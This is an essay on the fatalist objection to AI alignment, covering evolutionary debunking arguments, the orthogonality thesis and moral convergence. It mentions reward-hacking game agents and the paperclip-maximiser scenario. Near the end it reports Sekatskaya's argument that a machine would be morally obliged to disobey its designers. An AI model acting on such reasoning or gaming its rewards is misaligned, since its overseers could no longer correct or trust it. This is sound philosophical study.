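# Fatalist objections to AI alignment: should advanced agents be expected to share human values?

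## What the objection says

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act according to an intended set of values or intentions. The fatalist objection is to the most ambitious form of that effort, which is to give human values to the far more capable minds that may one day exist. Its proponents argue that humans care about what they do because of the history of one species on one planet. The minds that eventually spread through the galaxy will have a different history, so they will want different things, and nothing people do now can prevent it. They conclude that aligning those minds to human values is futile and may not even make sense as an aim.

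The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came close to stating all of this at once in an August 2024 interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He described people with a "fatalistic attitude towards alignment as a thing that can even make sense". They ask why minds that might explore the black hole at the centre of the galaxy or travel to Andromeda would privilege inclinations that humans owe to the African savannah. Patel was reporting this attitude rather than defending it, and he was unsure whether Nick Land, a British philosopher known for his writing on runaway technology, fairly represented it. No author appears to set out the whole argument under the name "fatalist objection". The numbered version is a reconstruction, and most writers who hold one part of it would reject another.

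### The argument in steps

- Premise 1: Human values are parochial. People hold them because of one group's particular history, and other minds have no independent reason to hold them.
- Premise 2: Neither reasoning nor social life leads other minds to the same values.
- Premise 3: Values change over long times and across space, and nothing holds them in place.
- First conclusion: Advanced agents will not share human values.
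- Premise 4: Alignment needs a definite set of human values and agents that share it.
- Second conclusion: Alignment to human values is not a coherent goal.
- Further claim, which only some people hold: This is no loss.

In this argument, a value is a standing preference by which an agent ranks outcomes or actions. Someone who values honesty consistently ranks an awkward truth above a comfortable lie. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes that writers on alignment tend to leave "values" undefined, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), an analysis of the literature, reports that they use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. Carlsmith reserves the word "values" for the criteria that determine which plans a model pursues, because training can get a model to output almost anything its developers want to hear. A chatbot's fluent explanation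 of why cruelty is wrong is good evidence that the model represents human views about cruelty, but much weaker evidence about which plans it would choose.

Final values are what an agent wants for its own sake, and instrumental values are what it wants only as a means. For a retired teacher who saves money to hear more live music, music is a final value and money is an instrumental one. The objection concerns final values. Nearly any long-lived agent would have a use for energy, but two agents that both want it may want it for incompatible ends. However, an instrumental value can become a final one. Carlsmith suggests that training might reward drives such as curiosity or survival because they are useful, until a system pursues them for their own sake, and he notes that some human final values may have begun that way too. If he is right, other minds could end up with a few recognisably human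 values that nobody taught them.

An advanced agent is a mind, artificial or descended from humans, that is far more capable than present humans and can shape the long-term future. An AI system that planned and ran the settlement of other stars would count, as would a heavily altered human descendant who did the same.

The taste for sugar is a simple example of a parochial value. Human ancestors who sought out ripe fruit got more energy from their food, but a mind that runs on electricity has no reason of its own to like sweetness. Premise 1 extends this account to fairness, honesty and love. Evolutionary debunking arguments in philosophy make a stronger claim, that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that undermines their justification. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that solving the alignment problem requires carefully addressing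 such arguments. They treat the evolutionary origin of human values as a problem for alignment research to work on rather than a reason to abandon it.

Premise 2 rules out one reply to the objection, that other minds might arrive at human values even if humans came by them through an accident of history. Two civilisations that never met could similarly both discover that there is no largest prime number. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, makes this reply more plausible. On this view, torturing a child for amusement would be wrong even if every mind in the universe approved. If there are such truths, a capable enough mind might find them, but it might also remain unmoved by them. The orthogonality thesis allows for this, since it claims that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal.

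Some writers refuse to predict how advanced agents will turn out. *Note on Anthropocentrism* (2020) discusses the philosopher David Roden, whose book *Posthuman Life* is about what humanity's technological successors could be like. Roden distrusts attempts to limit in advance how strange these successors might be, because he thinks such limits rest on human-centred notions of "value" and "agency". His view resembles premise 2 but gives it little support, because it also leaves open the possibility that the successors will be familiar.

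Premise 3 covers the case in which the first advanced agents start out with human values. An essay that Hot Air (2018) reposted describes how shared values might be lost as populations spread through space. Natural selection and cyborg technology could split them into different species, while each population develops its own languages, religions and political institutions, until they have trouble understanding one another's motives. This is an extrapolation from species and cultures on Earth, since nobody has observed an interstellar population. Premise 3 does not depend on space travel, because fast cultural change on a single planet could carry descendants just as far from present values.

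### Different by default, or different whatever anyone does

Fatalism is the view that what will happen will happen whatever anyone does about it. An ancient example is the "idle argument" that if a patient is fated to recover, the patient will recover with or without a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. But the patient may recover precisely because someone calls a doctor. The objection to alignment is called fatalist because it has the same form. According to the objection, advanced agents will not share human values, so there is no point in trying to influence their values.

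Premises 1 and 2 do not establish the fatalist conclusion, because they concern what other minds would come to value on their own, and people who build an AI system do not leave it on its own. No child works out English by pure reasoning, yet children of English speakers reliably learn it. The fatalist part of the argument therefore depends on premise 3, whose last clause, "nothing holds them in place", is ambiguous. If it means that nothing does so at present, the first conclusion is only that advanced agents will differ by default, if people carry on as they are. If it means that nothing ever could, advanced agents will differ whatever anyone does. The default claim is far weaker, because it allows that some intervention might work, while the fatalist claim requires every possible intervention to fail.

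Carlsmith accepts something like premises 1 and 2 but draws nearly the opposite practical lesson. He suggests that human civilisation carries a "seed of goodness" that is contingent to it and would not simply arise elsewhere if humanity died out, which is why he wants to carry it forward. He also declines to call alignment impossible, particularly for AI systems that are capable enough to help with safety work but not yet able to take over. He thinks "you have to try really hard", and worries that competition and speed might keep developers from doing so. Patel is more optimistic. He points out that training adjusts a model's parameters directly, which gives developers leverage that parents and teachers lack.

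All of this concerns how advanced agents start out. A determined fatalist could accept all of this and reply that a good start will not last a million years. The dispute between the default claim and the fatalist claim is therefore largely about whether anything can preserve values for that long.

### Four readings

Someone who calls alignment to human values hopeless may have any of four claims in mind:

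- Prediction: advanced agents will not share human values.
- Impossibility: nothing people do could make advanced agents share human values.
- Incoherence: "human values" names no definite target, so there is nothing to align an agent to.
- Indifference: it would be no loss if advanced agents did not share human values.

Someone can easily hold the prediction alone. An engineer may expect current training methods to produce systems with alien aims, and expect competing companies not to stop and develop better methods. She may still believe that better methods are possible, that human values are clear enough to aim at, and that failure would be a disaster. One version of the prediction is also not very worrying. Carlsmith replied to Patel that "even good futures will be weird", because people who reflect and make moral progress leave some of their old convictions behind. Future minds may therefore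 reject many of today's values and still hold values that people today would endorse after enough thought. Whether those minds "share human values" depends on whether the phrase means the values people hold now or the ones they would endorse after that thought.

*Open letter to doomers* shows that someone can believe alignment is impossible without being indifferent to the outcome. The writer considers alignment impossible, "literally and completely", and is extremely worried that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, is close. The letter is a plea to persuade as many people as it takes to stop AGI. Someone who makes that plea thinks there is something to lose, and has a definite enough idea of it to fear for it. The prediction that advanced AI will have alien values is also conditional here, since it applies only if someone builds such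 an AI.

Other impossibility claims concern guarantees, and they support the fatalist less than they seem to. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* dismisses alignment as "not a feasible safety goal". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects formal results of this kind. One is that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system able to run arbitrary programs satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs. Großmann adds that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. These results also limit what people can prove about a system, and a system can have good values without anyone being able to prove it. The fatalist needs the much stronger claim that no system with good values could exist or last.

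A different objection is that the goal of alignment is incoherent, like finding "the largest whole number", rather than clear but impossible to achieve, like building a perpetual motion machine. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding (2018) argued that researchers focus mostly on the machine's goals and on how human preferences map to them, and too little on the preferences themselves, which he called "non-unique". *Bounded Alignment* (2025) questions even the word "alignment", arguing that it implies a target and that nobody can rigorously define a unique set of values to serve as one.

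Großmann divides the difficulty into a normative problem (what should the target be?), an epistemic one (what do people want, and what will actions lead to?) and a dynamic one (what if the target changes?). Only the normative problem is clearly about whether a target exists. The epistemic problem assumes that people want something, and the dynamic problem assumes that there is a target at any given moment, even if it later changes. The dynamic problem becomes more serious when the AI system itself changes the target. If widespread use of AI shifts the norms by which people judge AI, a system could come to match human values partly by changing them. Großmann still calls alignment "an important form of risk control", so he accepts a version of the incoherence claim without being indifferent to alignment.

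A person can also accept the incoherence claim without accepting the prediction. They might think that "human values", like "human cuisine", names no single set of things, yet expect AI systems trained on human writing to pick up a recognisably human mixture. If "human values" meant nothing definite at all, neither would the numbered argument's first conclusion, that advanced agents will not share them. A defender can answer that a vague term still excludes some things, as "human cuisine" excludes gravel. But if the term is definite enough for agents to fail to share human values, it is also definite enough to give developers a rough target.

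The step to the second conclusion also has a gap. Premise 4 and the first conclusion together imply that alignment will fail, not that it is incoherent. To show incoherence, the argument also needs the claim that no definite set of human values exists, which premises 1 to 3 do not establish. Premise 4 is also specifically about values. Großmann cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between five things an AI system might align with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to a friend's wedding. A flight that lands the day after the ceremony would satisfy her instruction but not her intention. She may prefer a night flight although sleep is in her interest, and her values may include flying less. An assistant could follow the instruction or the intention well without sharing her values. Carlsmith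 similarly separates a minimal goal, that AI systems do not kill or violently disempower people, from the much broader goal of a good future. Even if the second conclusion were sound, it would count mainly against the broader goal.

The remaining objection is indifference, the view that nothing would be lost if AI systems did not share human values. A person could hold it while believing that developers can give AI systems human values, that those values are definite, and that developers will probably succeed. Few writers state this view so plainly. *Cosmicism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft's picture of humanity as insignificant in a vast, indifferent universe and proposes a less human-centred approach to AI. Benjamin Bratton, who directs the research programme Antikythera, asks whether aligning machine intelligence to human wishes is useful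 for design or "a dubious metaphysics", and he would rather steer AI towards what he calls planetary sapience. Both propose a different aim for AI, so neither position is indifferent to how it turns out. Cosmic insignificance is also weak support for indifference, since a universe indifferent to human values would be equally indifferent to whatever replaced them.

*On seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* raises a harder version of the objection. A future in which alien AIs replaced everyone would soon look incomprehensible and empty to present people, but so would one in which humanity had spent a million years growing into something the size of a galaxy. If both look meaningless now, is there any reason beyond the near term to strive for one over the other? Carlsmith answered a similar worry with an analogy to mathematics. A visitor to a future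 civilisation might be unable to tell whether its answer to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, was correct, but the answer would still be right or wrong, and it would still matter which.

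## Where human values come from, and whether their origin discredits them

Premise 1 of the fatalist objection, that human values are parochial, combines a claim about how those values arose with a claim about whether other minds would have a reason to share them. Biologists can investigate the first claim, but the second is philosophical, and philosophers disagree about how much the biology helps answer it.

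### Darwin's bees

Charles Darwin gave an extreme illustration of premise 1 in *The Descent of Man* (1871). If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and no one would think of interfering. Worker bees do kill the drones, which are their brothers, and queens kill their daughters. Darwin thought natural selection had almost certainly produced this hatred between close relatives because it served the hive.

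These bee-like people would still have a conscience. Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire one once its intellect came close to the human level. Such an animal enjoys company and feels some sympathy for its companions, but it sometimes acts on a passing impulse such as hunger instead. Hunger is hard to recall vividly once it has gone, whereas the social instinct is always there, so an animal that remembers what it did will look back with dissatisfaction. Language then lets the community state what it expects of each member, and habit strengthens the tendency to comply. An intelligent worker bee could therefore feel real remorse for having spared her brother. Darwin compared conscience to the sense of beauty, which various animals have although they admire very different things.

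The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a "superior bee" would want a milder way of controlling the population. Darwin, in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), doubted it, since many human societies had resorted to killing infant girls. Sidgwick's objection is an early version of the claim that reasoning brings different minds to similar values, which would count against premise 2. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for presenting the bees' brutality as moral. She also feared that morality would lose its authority once people believed his account of its origin, which she said would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". Darwin replied that he hoped few people believed in the permanence of virtue on so weak a basis.

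The philosopher Sharon Street used similar cases to support a more careful claim in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). If humans had evolved more like lions, men would often feel that the situation called for killing children who were not their own, and the children's mothers would not hold it against them. If humans had evolved more like bonobos, they would feel drawn to sex with many partners in many circumstances. If they had evolved more like social insects, they would care intensely about the community and see their own survival as good only when it was useful to others. Street concludes that people's considered moral judgements would also have been different, in loosely corresponding ways.

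Street's evidence is the pattern of judgements people make across cultures. Most people think they have a reason to survive and to help their families, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return good treatment. They also admire altruists and shun or punish those who deliberately do harm. Street then reverses each judgement, so that being helped by someone, for example, becomes a reason to hurt them. Creatures that lived by the reversed list would leave few descendants, and no such list predominates in human societies. She adds that chimpanzees seem to favour those who have groomed them, fed them or backed them in disputes over rank, though she says such claims need more testing.

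In Street's account, natural selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and these tendencies influenced the moral judgements people made once they had language. She does not think people inherit the judgements themselves genetically. Culture and reflection also influence these judgements, and people can notice a tendency in themselves and disown it. She presents the evolutionary story as informed speculation and her philosophical argument as conditional on it.

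The pattern alone does not show how much of the influence was genetic. Cultural selection would produce much the same list, because a society that taught its members to attack their children would also die out, whatever their genes. But this hardly matters for premise 1, because a cultural history is as particular as a biological one.

### Some values are more local than others

Some human values are probably more specific to humans than others, and tastes that depend on the human body seem the most specific. People like a room at about 20°C and recoil from the smell of rotting meat, but a mind without a similar body would have no reason for either reaction.

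Care for kin and young is more widespread. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that human values can be "informally decomposed" into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who described seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Most of these are fairly localized in the older parts of the brain, below the cortex. The care system, for example, involves part of the hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin, and prompts tenderness towards offspring. The panic or grief system makes a young animal distressed when it loses contact with its mother.

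The shared brain circuits and behaviours are evidence, but the decomposition of human values into three layers is a conjecture, which Sarma and Hay offer as a framework for research without new data. They suggest a future test in which software that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour could analyse videos of people and of other mammals, and researchers could compare the results. Even a close match would not show that mammals share a morality. The list includes rage as well as care, male lions sometimes kill cubs fathered by other males, and mammals that share a capacity for care may still care for different individuals.

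Reciprocity may be even less specific to our lineage. Biologists explain it with the theory of reciprocal altruism, which holds that individuals do better by helping those who are likely to help them in return. That explanation does not depend on being a mammal, or even on having a body, so in principle any social species might develop something like gratitude and resentment, though this is conjecture. The theory identifies an advantage, but it does not guarantee that reciprocity will evolve in every lineage, and bees maintain an elaborate society mainly through kinship. Chimpanzees do not provide an independent case either, since they and humans may have inherited the same tendency from a common ancestor. Similarly, thousands of species have the mammalian emotions, but if they all inherited them from one ancestor, they are evidence of only one evolutionary event.

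Researchers can observe how common a value is among animals on Earth, but no one has observed whether it would also be common elsewhere. Premise 1 is therefore most secure for bodily tastes, and few people would mind if nobody in the distant future liked sugar. It is less secure for fairness and gratitude, which people would be much sorrier to lose.

### The debunking argument

Cobbe's fear survives in modern philosophy as the evolutionary debunking argument, which has three steps:

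- Causal claim: natural selection significantly shaped some or all human values.
- Epistemic claim: natural selection does not track moral truth.
- Conclusion: the values it shaped are unjustified.

The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrated the reasoning with a pill. In Dale and Saad's version, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have any grounds for the belief, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab is in fact native to Australia, but you should suspend judgement until you can consult a botanist.

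The argument applies only to values that come with a claim to be correct. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong usually means that it would be a mistake to think otherwise, and the argument challenges that claim. Someone who likes sweet food makes no such claim, so they have nothing to justify.

Most of the dispute is about the epistemic claim. Street defends it with a dilemma for moral realists, who hold that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Realists must say that natural selection was either related or unrelated to those truths. If it was unrelated, forming moral views under its influence is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck.

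Realists can answer that people reflect on their values and correct them. Street replies that reflection means testing some moral judgements against others, and that natural selection influenced all of them. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Yet she also notes that more and more people reject the deep human tendency to treat outsiders worse, which shows how much reflection can change. The main question is whether such a change brings people closer to a truth or only makes their judgements more consistent with one another. Consistency alone cannot settle this, because two equally consistent sets of values can still conflict.

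The other option for realists is to say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Her rival hypothesis, the adaptive link account, is that moral judgements helped people reproduce by prompting useful behaviour, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children did so, and left more descendants as a result. This explanation works whether or not the judgement was true. Street considers it simpler, clearer and more informative than the tracking account. It also explains the bias against outsiders. The tracking account cannot explain that bias as a grasp of moral truth, because most realists think the bias is mistaken.

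Realists have contested both parts of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. He concludes that either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced about moral knowledge, but his defence leaves those doubts in place.

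Street and Joyce offer global versions of the argument, which target all values in some domain, such as morality. Joyce argues that moral thinking comes from an innate capacity that evolved to support cooperation, so moral truths play no part in explaining why people think morally. Local versions target only particular values. Philosophers have used them against retribution, the preference for one's own species, and rules that forbid an act even when it would have the best consequences.

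Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer a local version that discredits egoism but not universal benevolence, the impartial concern for everyone's good. Natural selection readily explains why people favour themselves, but it does not obviously explain equal concern for distant strangers. If natural selection did not produce that concern, its origin gives no reason to distrust it. A defender of the global argument can reply that benevolence may simply extend feelings that did evolve. Darwin thought that natural selection had strengthened sympathy, because communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish, and that social instincts, aided by intellect and habit, lead naturally to the golden rule. He also noted that animals direct their sympathy only towards members of their own community. Selection may therefore have produced sympathy but not its extension to everyone, and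 de Lazari-Radek and Singer need to show that reason extended it. If they succeed, the argument discredits some of the most parochial human values but leaves universal benevolence, the value other minds would have the best reason to share.

### What debunking would mean for alignment

Dale and Saad ask what follows for AI if some version of the argument is right. They start with an extreme version, the Ambitious argument. Its premise is that human values are products of evolution that do not track moral truth, and its conclusion is that those values are "deeply, universally, and irremediably mistaken". On this view, nobody can make even a reasonable guess at the correct values, so the alignment problem is intractable. Building an AI system to follow the true moral theory, whatever that turns out to be, would not avoid the problem, because choosing that goal is itself a moral judgement, which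 the argument also undermines.

The pill example supports only the conclusion that a belief is unjustified. The Ambitious argument concludes that human values are mistaken, so its defenders also have to show that true values are unlikely to arise by chance. Street supports this by pointing out how many moral judgements are logically possible, including the judgement that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Even so, "unlikely to be right" is a weaker conclusion than "irremediably mistaken". Dale and Saad do not endorse the Ambitious argument, and they consider global versions the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to abandon most of what one believes.

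They identify four respects in which debunking arguments differ, each of which affects how much trouble they cause for alignment:

- Scope. An argument may target all values or only some. Even a narrow one can leave an awkward gap. If it debunked the belief that humans matter more than other beings, developers would still need some view about how humans and AI systems compare.
- Room for correction. If people can correct the debunked values, developers can use the corrected ones. If not, developers might rely on values that the argument leaves alone, or deploy the system only where the debunked values are irrelevant.
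- Depth of error. Human values might be wrong in ways that matter enormously, or they might be parochial approximations that are roughly right. An AI system aligned to them would risk a moral catastrophe in the former case and produce tolerable results in the latter.
- Assumptions about the nature of morality. Some arguments work only if moral facts are independent of human attitudes. People who think that moral facts depend on those attitudes can accept such an argument and keep their values.

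Suppose an engineer's values are correct, but misleading evidence makes the Ambitious argument look convincing to her. Dale and Saad think she should not simply give an AI system those values. A debunking argument can therefore affect what developers ought to do even if it is unsound.

Debunking arguments can also affect the AI system directly. A system that never met them in training might encounter them after deployment and change its values. Removing the relevant ideas from its training data would probably fail because they are scattered through so much text, and a capable system might treat the gap as a sign that the arguments were strong. A system trained to take debunking arguments seriously has a particular reason to apply them to itself, since it would know that humans chose its initial values and that natural selection shaped those humans.

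Dale and Saad would rather AI systems change their values too little than too much, because people can correct excess caution later. They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when a large share of its members agreed. In their example, three copies of a language model play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. After reading fabricated evidence against the belief that premature death is bad, they vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person for a slightly larger budget. One vote against would prevent the killing. The proposal depends on the members differing enough that the same argument won't persuade them all, and copies of one model may well share blind spots.

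### Can a value survive an account of its origin?

One common reply is that the debunking argument proves too much, because evolution also shaped people's sense of what they have reason to believe. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard course handout, presents the reply that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and few people would accept that what counts as good evidence depends on their attitudes. Street can explain why evolution made people good at noticing fires and predators, since ancestors who failed to notice them died. But that explanation does not cover the principle that one should doubt beliefs with unreliable origins, which is a judgement about reasons. If the principle's evolutionary history discredits it, the debunking argument loses its own justification for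 doubting beliefs. This reply is effective against sweeping versions of the argument, but much less so against a local version, which can take ordinary standards of evidence for granted.

Another reply is that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is justified. A person may first believe a theorem because a teacher frightened them into it, and later learn the proof. It is harder to say what would serve as a proof in ethics. People can ask a botanist to check a belief about baobabs, but they can check a moral belief only against the facts and other moral beliefs. Whether that is good enough depends on the disputed question of whether moral beliefs can be used to test one another when their shared origin makes them all suspect. A fatalist who says only that human values evolved on the savannah has made a claim about what caused those values, and still needs to defend the claim that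 this origin makes them unjustified.

Constructivists avoid the problem by giving up realism. On their view, moral facts depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements. In one version that Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so in reflective equilibrium, the state they would reach by adjusting their judgements until these fitted together. People can still be wrong about their reasons, because their present judgements may not survive that process. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. It would be odd to debunk table manners because they might have been different, since everyone knows that they depend on what people accept. A contingent value can likewise bind those who hold it. For example, a woman who might never have met her friends can still owe them loyalty.

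Constructivism does not protect every value. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up the belief on learning how it evolved. By the constructivist's own account, evidence of how the belief evolved would then count against it. They also point out that a debunking argument might target constructivism, which is itself a theory about morality.

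Constructivism is a mixed result for the fatalist because it lets people keep their values in good conscience but also implies the second half of premise 1. If human attitudes determine what is good for humans to pursue, creatures with different attitudes need not be making a mistake when they pursue something else. If realism is correct and there are independent moral truths, other minds have the same reason as humans to respect them, but humans then have to explain how they could know those truths. Biology supports the claim that human values have a particular history, but it does not decide between constructivism and realism, so the claim that other minds have no reason to share those values depends on philosophy.

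Premise 1 therefore shows at most that human values are contingent. Human beings could have valued other things, and would have if their ancestors had lived like lions or bees. This does not make their actual values worthless unless a global debunking argument succeeds. It also does not imply that other minds will have different values. Sarma and Hay point out that a child can learn a culture's food rituals without living through the history that produced them, and that an AI system may be able to do the same.

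## Whether other minds would arrive at the same values on their own

Premise 2 of the fatalist objection concerns minds that do not learn human values from humans, such as an AI system whose developers never managed to give it those values, or a civilisation that humans never met. Such minds might still reach human values by reasoning about what is worth wanting, or because they have to live alongside other agents. Nearly all agents also need some of the same means to achieve their goals, so very different minds could behave alike.

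### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that "intelligence" here means only the ability to attain goals, whatever they are. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns all the matter it can reach, including people, into paperclips. It does this without any error of reasoning, and it may know that people object.

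Bostrom qualified the orthogonality thesis with the words "more or less", which leave room for exceptions. For example, a thermostat cannot have the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, because it cannot represent that goal. An agent whose final goal was to be stupid would also not stay intelligent for long.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argued for a similar conclusion from the number of possible minds. A trillion bits of information could specify up to 2 to the power of a trillion different minds. A claim that all of them have some property has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has it has as many chances to be true. Human minds are only a tiny fraction of these possible minds, and they resemble each other because they share an ancestry and a brain design. Someone who says that any intelligent being would come to value kindness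 is generalising from this small, similar group to all the rest.

Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* also gives a fictional example. As *Deep atheism and AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2024) retells it, humans meet an insect-like crystalline species that eats its own children, who are conscious and suffer. The aliens' word for "good" translates as "to eat children". They kept the practice even once they had the power to change it, so they still endorse their values on reflection. Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" for the outlook behind such stories, which extends the atheist's mistrust of God to nature and to intelligence on its own. But he also observes that a person who follows the evidence can end up trusting things, including parents, institutions and natural processes. Whether intelligence deserves such trust depends on how often it comes with good values.

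The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not settle whether other minds would arrive at human values on their own. Almost all possible strings of a thousand letters are gibberish, but novels are not, because novelists do not pick letters at random. Natural selection and AI developers do not pick minds at random either. The thesis could be true even if 99 in every 100 advanced minds turned out to be kind. A fatalist who relies on premise 2 is predicting what actual minds will be like, and so has to show that the processes producing them do not favour human values.

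### Reasoning about what to want

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reasoning can change what someone ultimately wants. The 2015 Oxford University Press essay *What might superintelligences value?* presents the two sides as followers of David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Humeans think beliefs have to fit the world but desires do not. Someone standing in the rain is mistaken to believe it is dry, but not to want it to be. Kantians, in the essay's account, think some things are worth wanting and others are not, and that the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more.

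A reader complained in a comment that the essay misrepresented both philosophers. Hume did allow that facts can change desires. Someone who wants to drink what is in a glass because they believe it is gin will stop wanting to when they learn it is petrol. But the desire that changes is instrumental, since the person still wants gin. For other minds to converge on human values, reasoning would have to change their final desires too.

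Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that a superintelligence could question its own goals. As Dung summarises their case, humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, and a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at every kind of thinking, so it should be able to ask this too. It should then notice that making paperclips and nothing else is not worthwhile. Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis is false if "intelligence" means the kind an out-of-control superintelligence would need to threaten humanity, though they do not reject the thesis under every reading. On their view, a machine that could outwit everyone could also think about its goals.

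Peter Railton (2020) made a more cautious argument that is also more relevant to what is likely. He suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations depend on each other, and he cited the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a system with high general intelligence would normally acquire moral sensitivity too, and nobody could easily remove it without damaging the system's other abilities. Railton did not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it undermines the prediction that people often base on that thesis.

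Dung replies that both arguments confuse moral ability with moral motivation. A superintelligence might give the best answers to questions about what one ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about morality. It could also reconsider its goals, but it would have no motive to change them. A machine that wants only paperclips would judge a new goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it, and that would nearly always be fewer than if it kept its current goal.

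People seem to revise their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would not. He offers two explanations. The first is that humans' final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. But this implies that a person's devotion to justice or to a friend is not a final goal, and those are the values at issue. The second is that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence and goals might be independent in machines even if they are linked in people.

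The reply works well against the idea that a mind with one fixed goal would reason its way out of it, but less well against Railton, who was concerned with how a mind first gets its goals. A system that learned what matters to others while learning how the world works might come to care about them before it had any settled goal to protect. The evidence from psychopaths doesn't clearly support either side. Railton cited them because their moral and cognitive deficits occur together, but Dung mentions them as possible examples of people who understand morality and are unmoved by it.

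#### Would moral truth move a machine?

Olle Häggström (2018) described another way that reasoning might lead to good behaviour. If there are objective moral truths and minds can know them, a superintelligence would know them. If the strong form of moral internalism is also true, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, so the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

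These assumptions are fairly popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. Fewer may hold both views, because realists are less likely than others to be internalists. Many internalists accept only a weaker form, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or rational in practice, and a machine might be neither.

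Even strong internalism does not show that a superintelligence would act morally. Strong internalists do not deny that a professor of moral philosophy could give wise advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They say that such a professor uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them, and so is not making genuine moral judgements. Likewise, they can accept that a superintelligence might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. They would only add that the announcement was insincere, which Dung calls "not comforting".

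Even if a superintelligence finds moral truths and acts on them, people might dislike the result. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks that if moral truths were objective, like mathematical ones, humans and machines would have "a decent chance" of agreeing about values. But she argues that a machine would be morally obliged to disobey its designers if it found that their values contradicted the true ones.

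The Oxford University Press essay describes a bleaker possibility, in which superintelligences trying to understand the universe discover a God or a cosmic purpose. Humans have no grounds to assume that either would have any interest in them, so machines that began as friends of humanity might conclude that humans do not matter and reluctantly set them aside. The essay suggests that trying to build friendly machines could backfire. Only a machine that understands from the inside what it is like to have goals and to suffer could be reliably friendly, but such a machine would be a rational agent and could therefore be persuaded to change its goals. This is speculation, supported only by the fact that humans do not yet understand the universe well enough to rule out such a purpose.

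Reasoning would lead other minds to human values only if four conditions held: moral truths exist, capable minds find them, finding them changes what those minds want, and the truths resemble human values. Someone who gave each condition a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all four at about 24 per cent. Those odds are too low to stake humanity's future on, but a fatalist who rules out convergence altogether has to explain which of the four conditions is close to impossible.

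### Heylighen's argument from the frame problem

Dung proposes that anyone who wants to refute the orthogonality thesis must show that a mind needs particular final goals to have, or to learn, certain abilities. He thinks that present AI research is evidence against such a need. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, which scores what the system does, and training makes the system better at collecting reward. Almost any reward function will work if rewards are not too rare. Some game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points by moving in circles indefinitely, which defeats the purpose of the game. Dung accepts that this evidence is limited, since it is still unknown whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from an equally wide variety of rewards.

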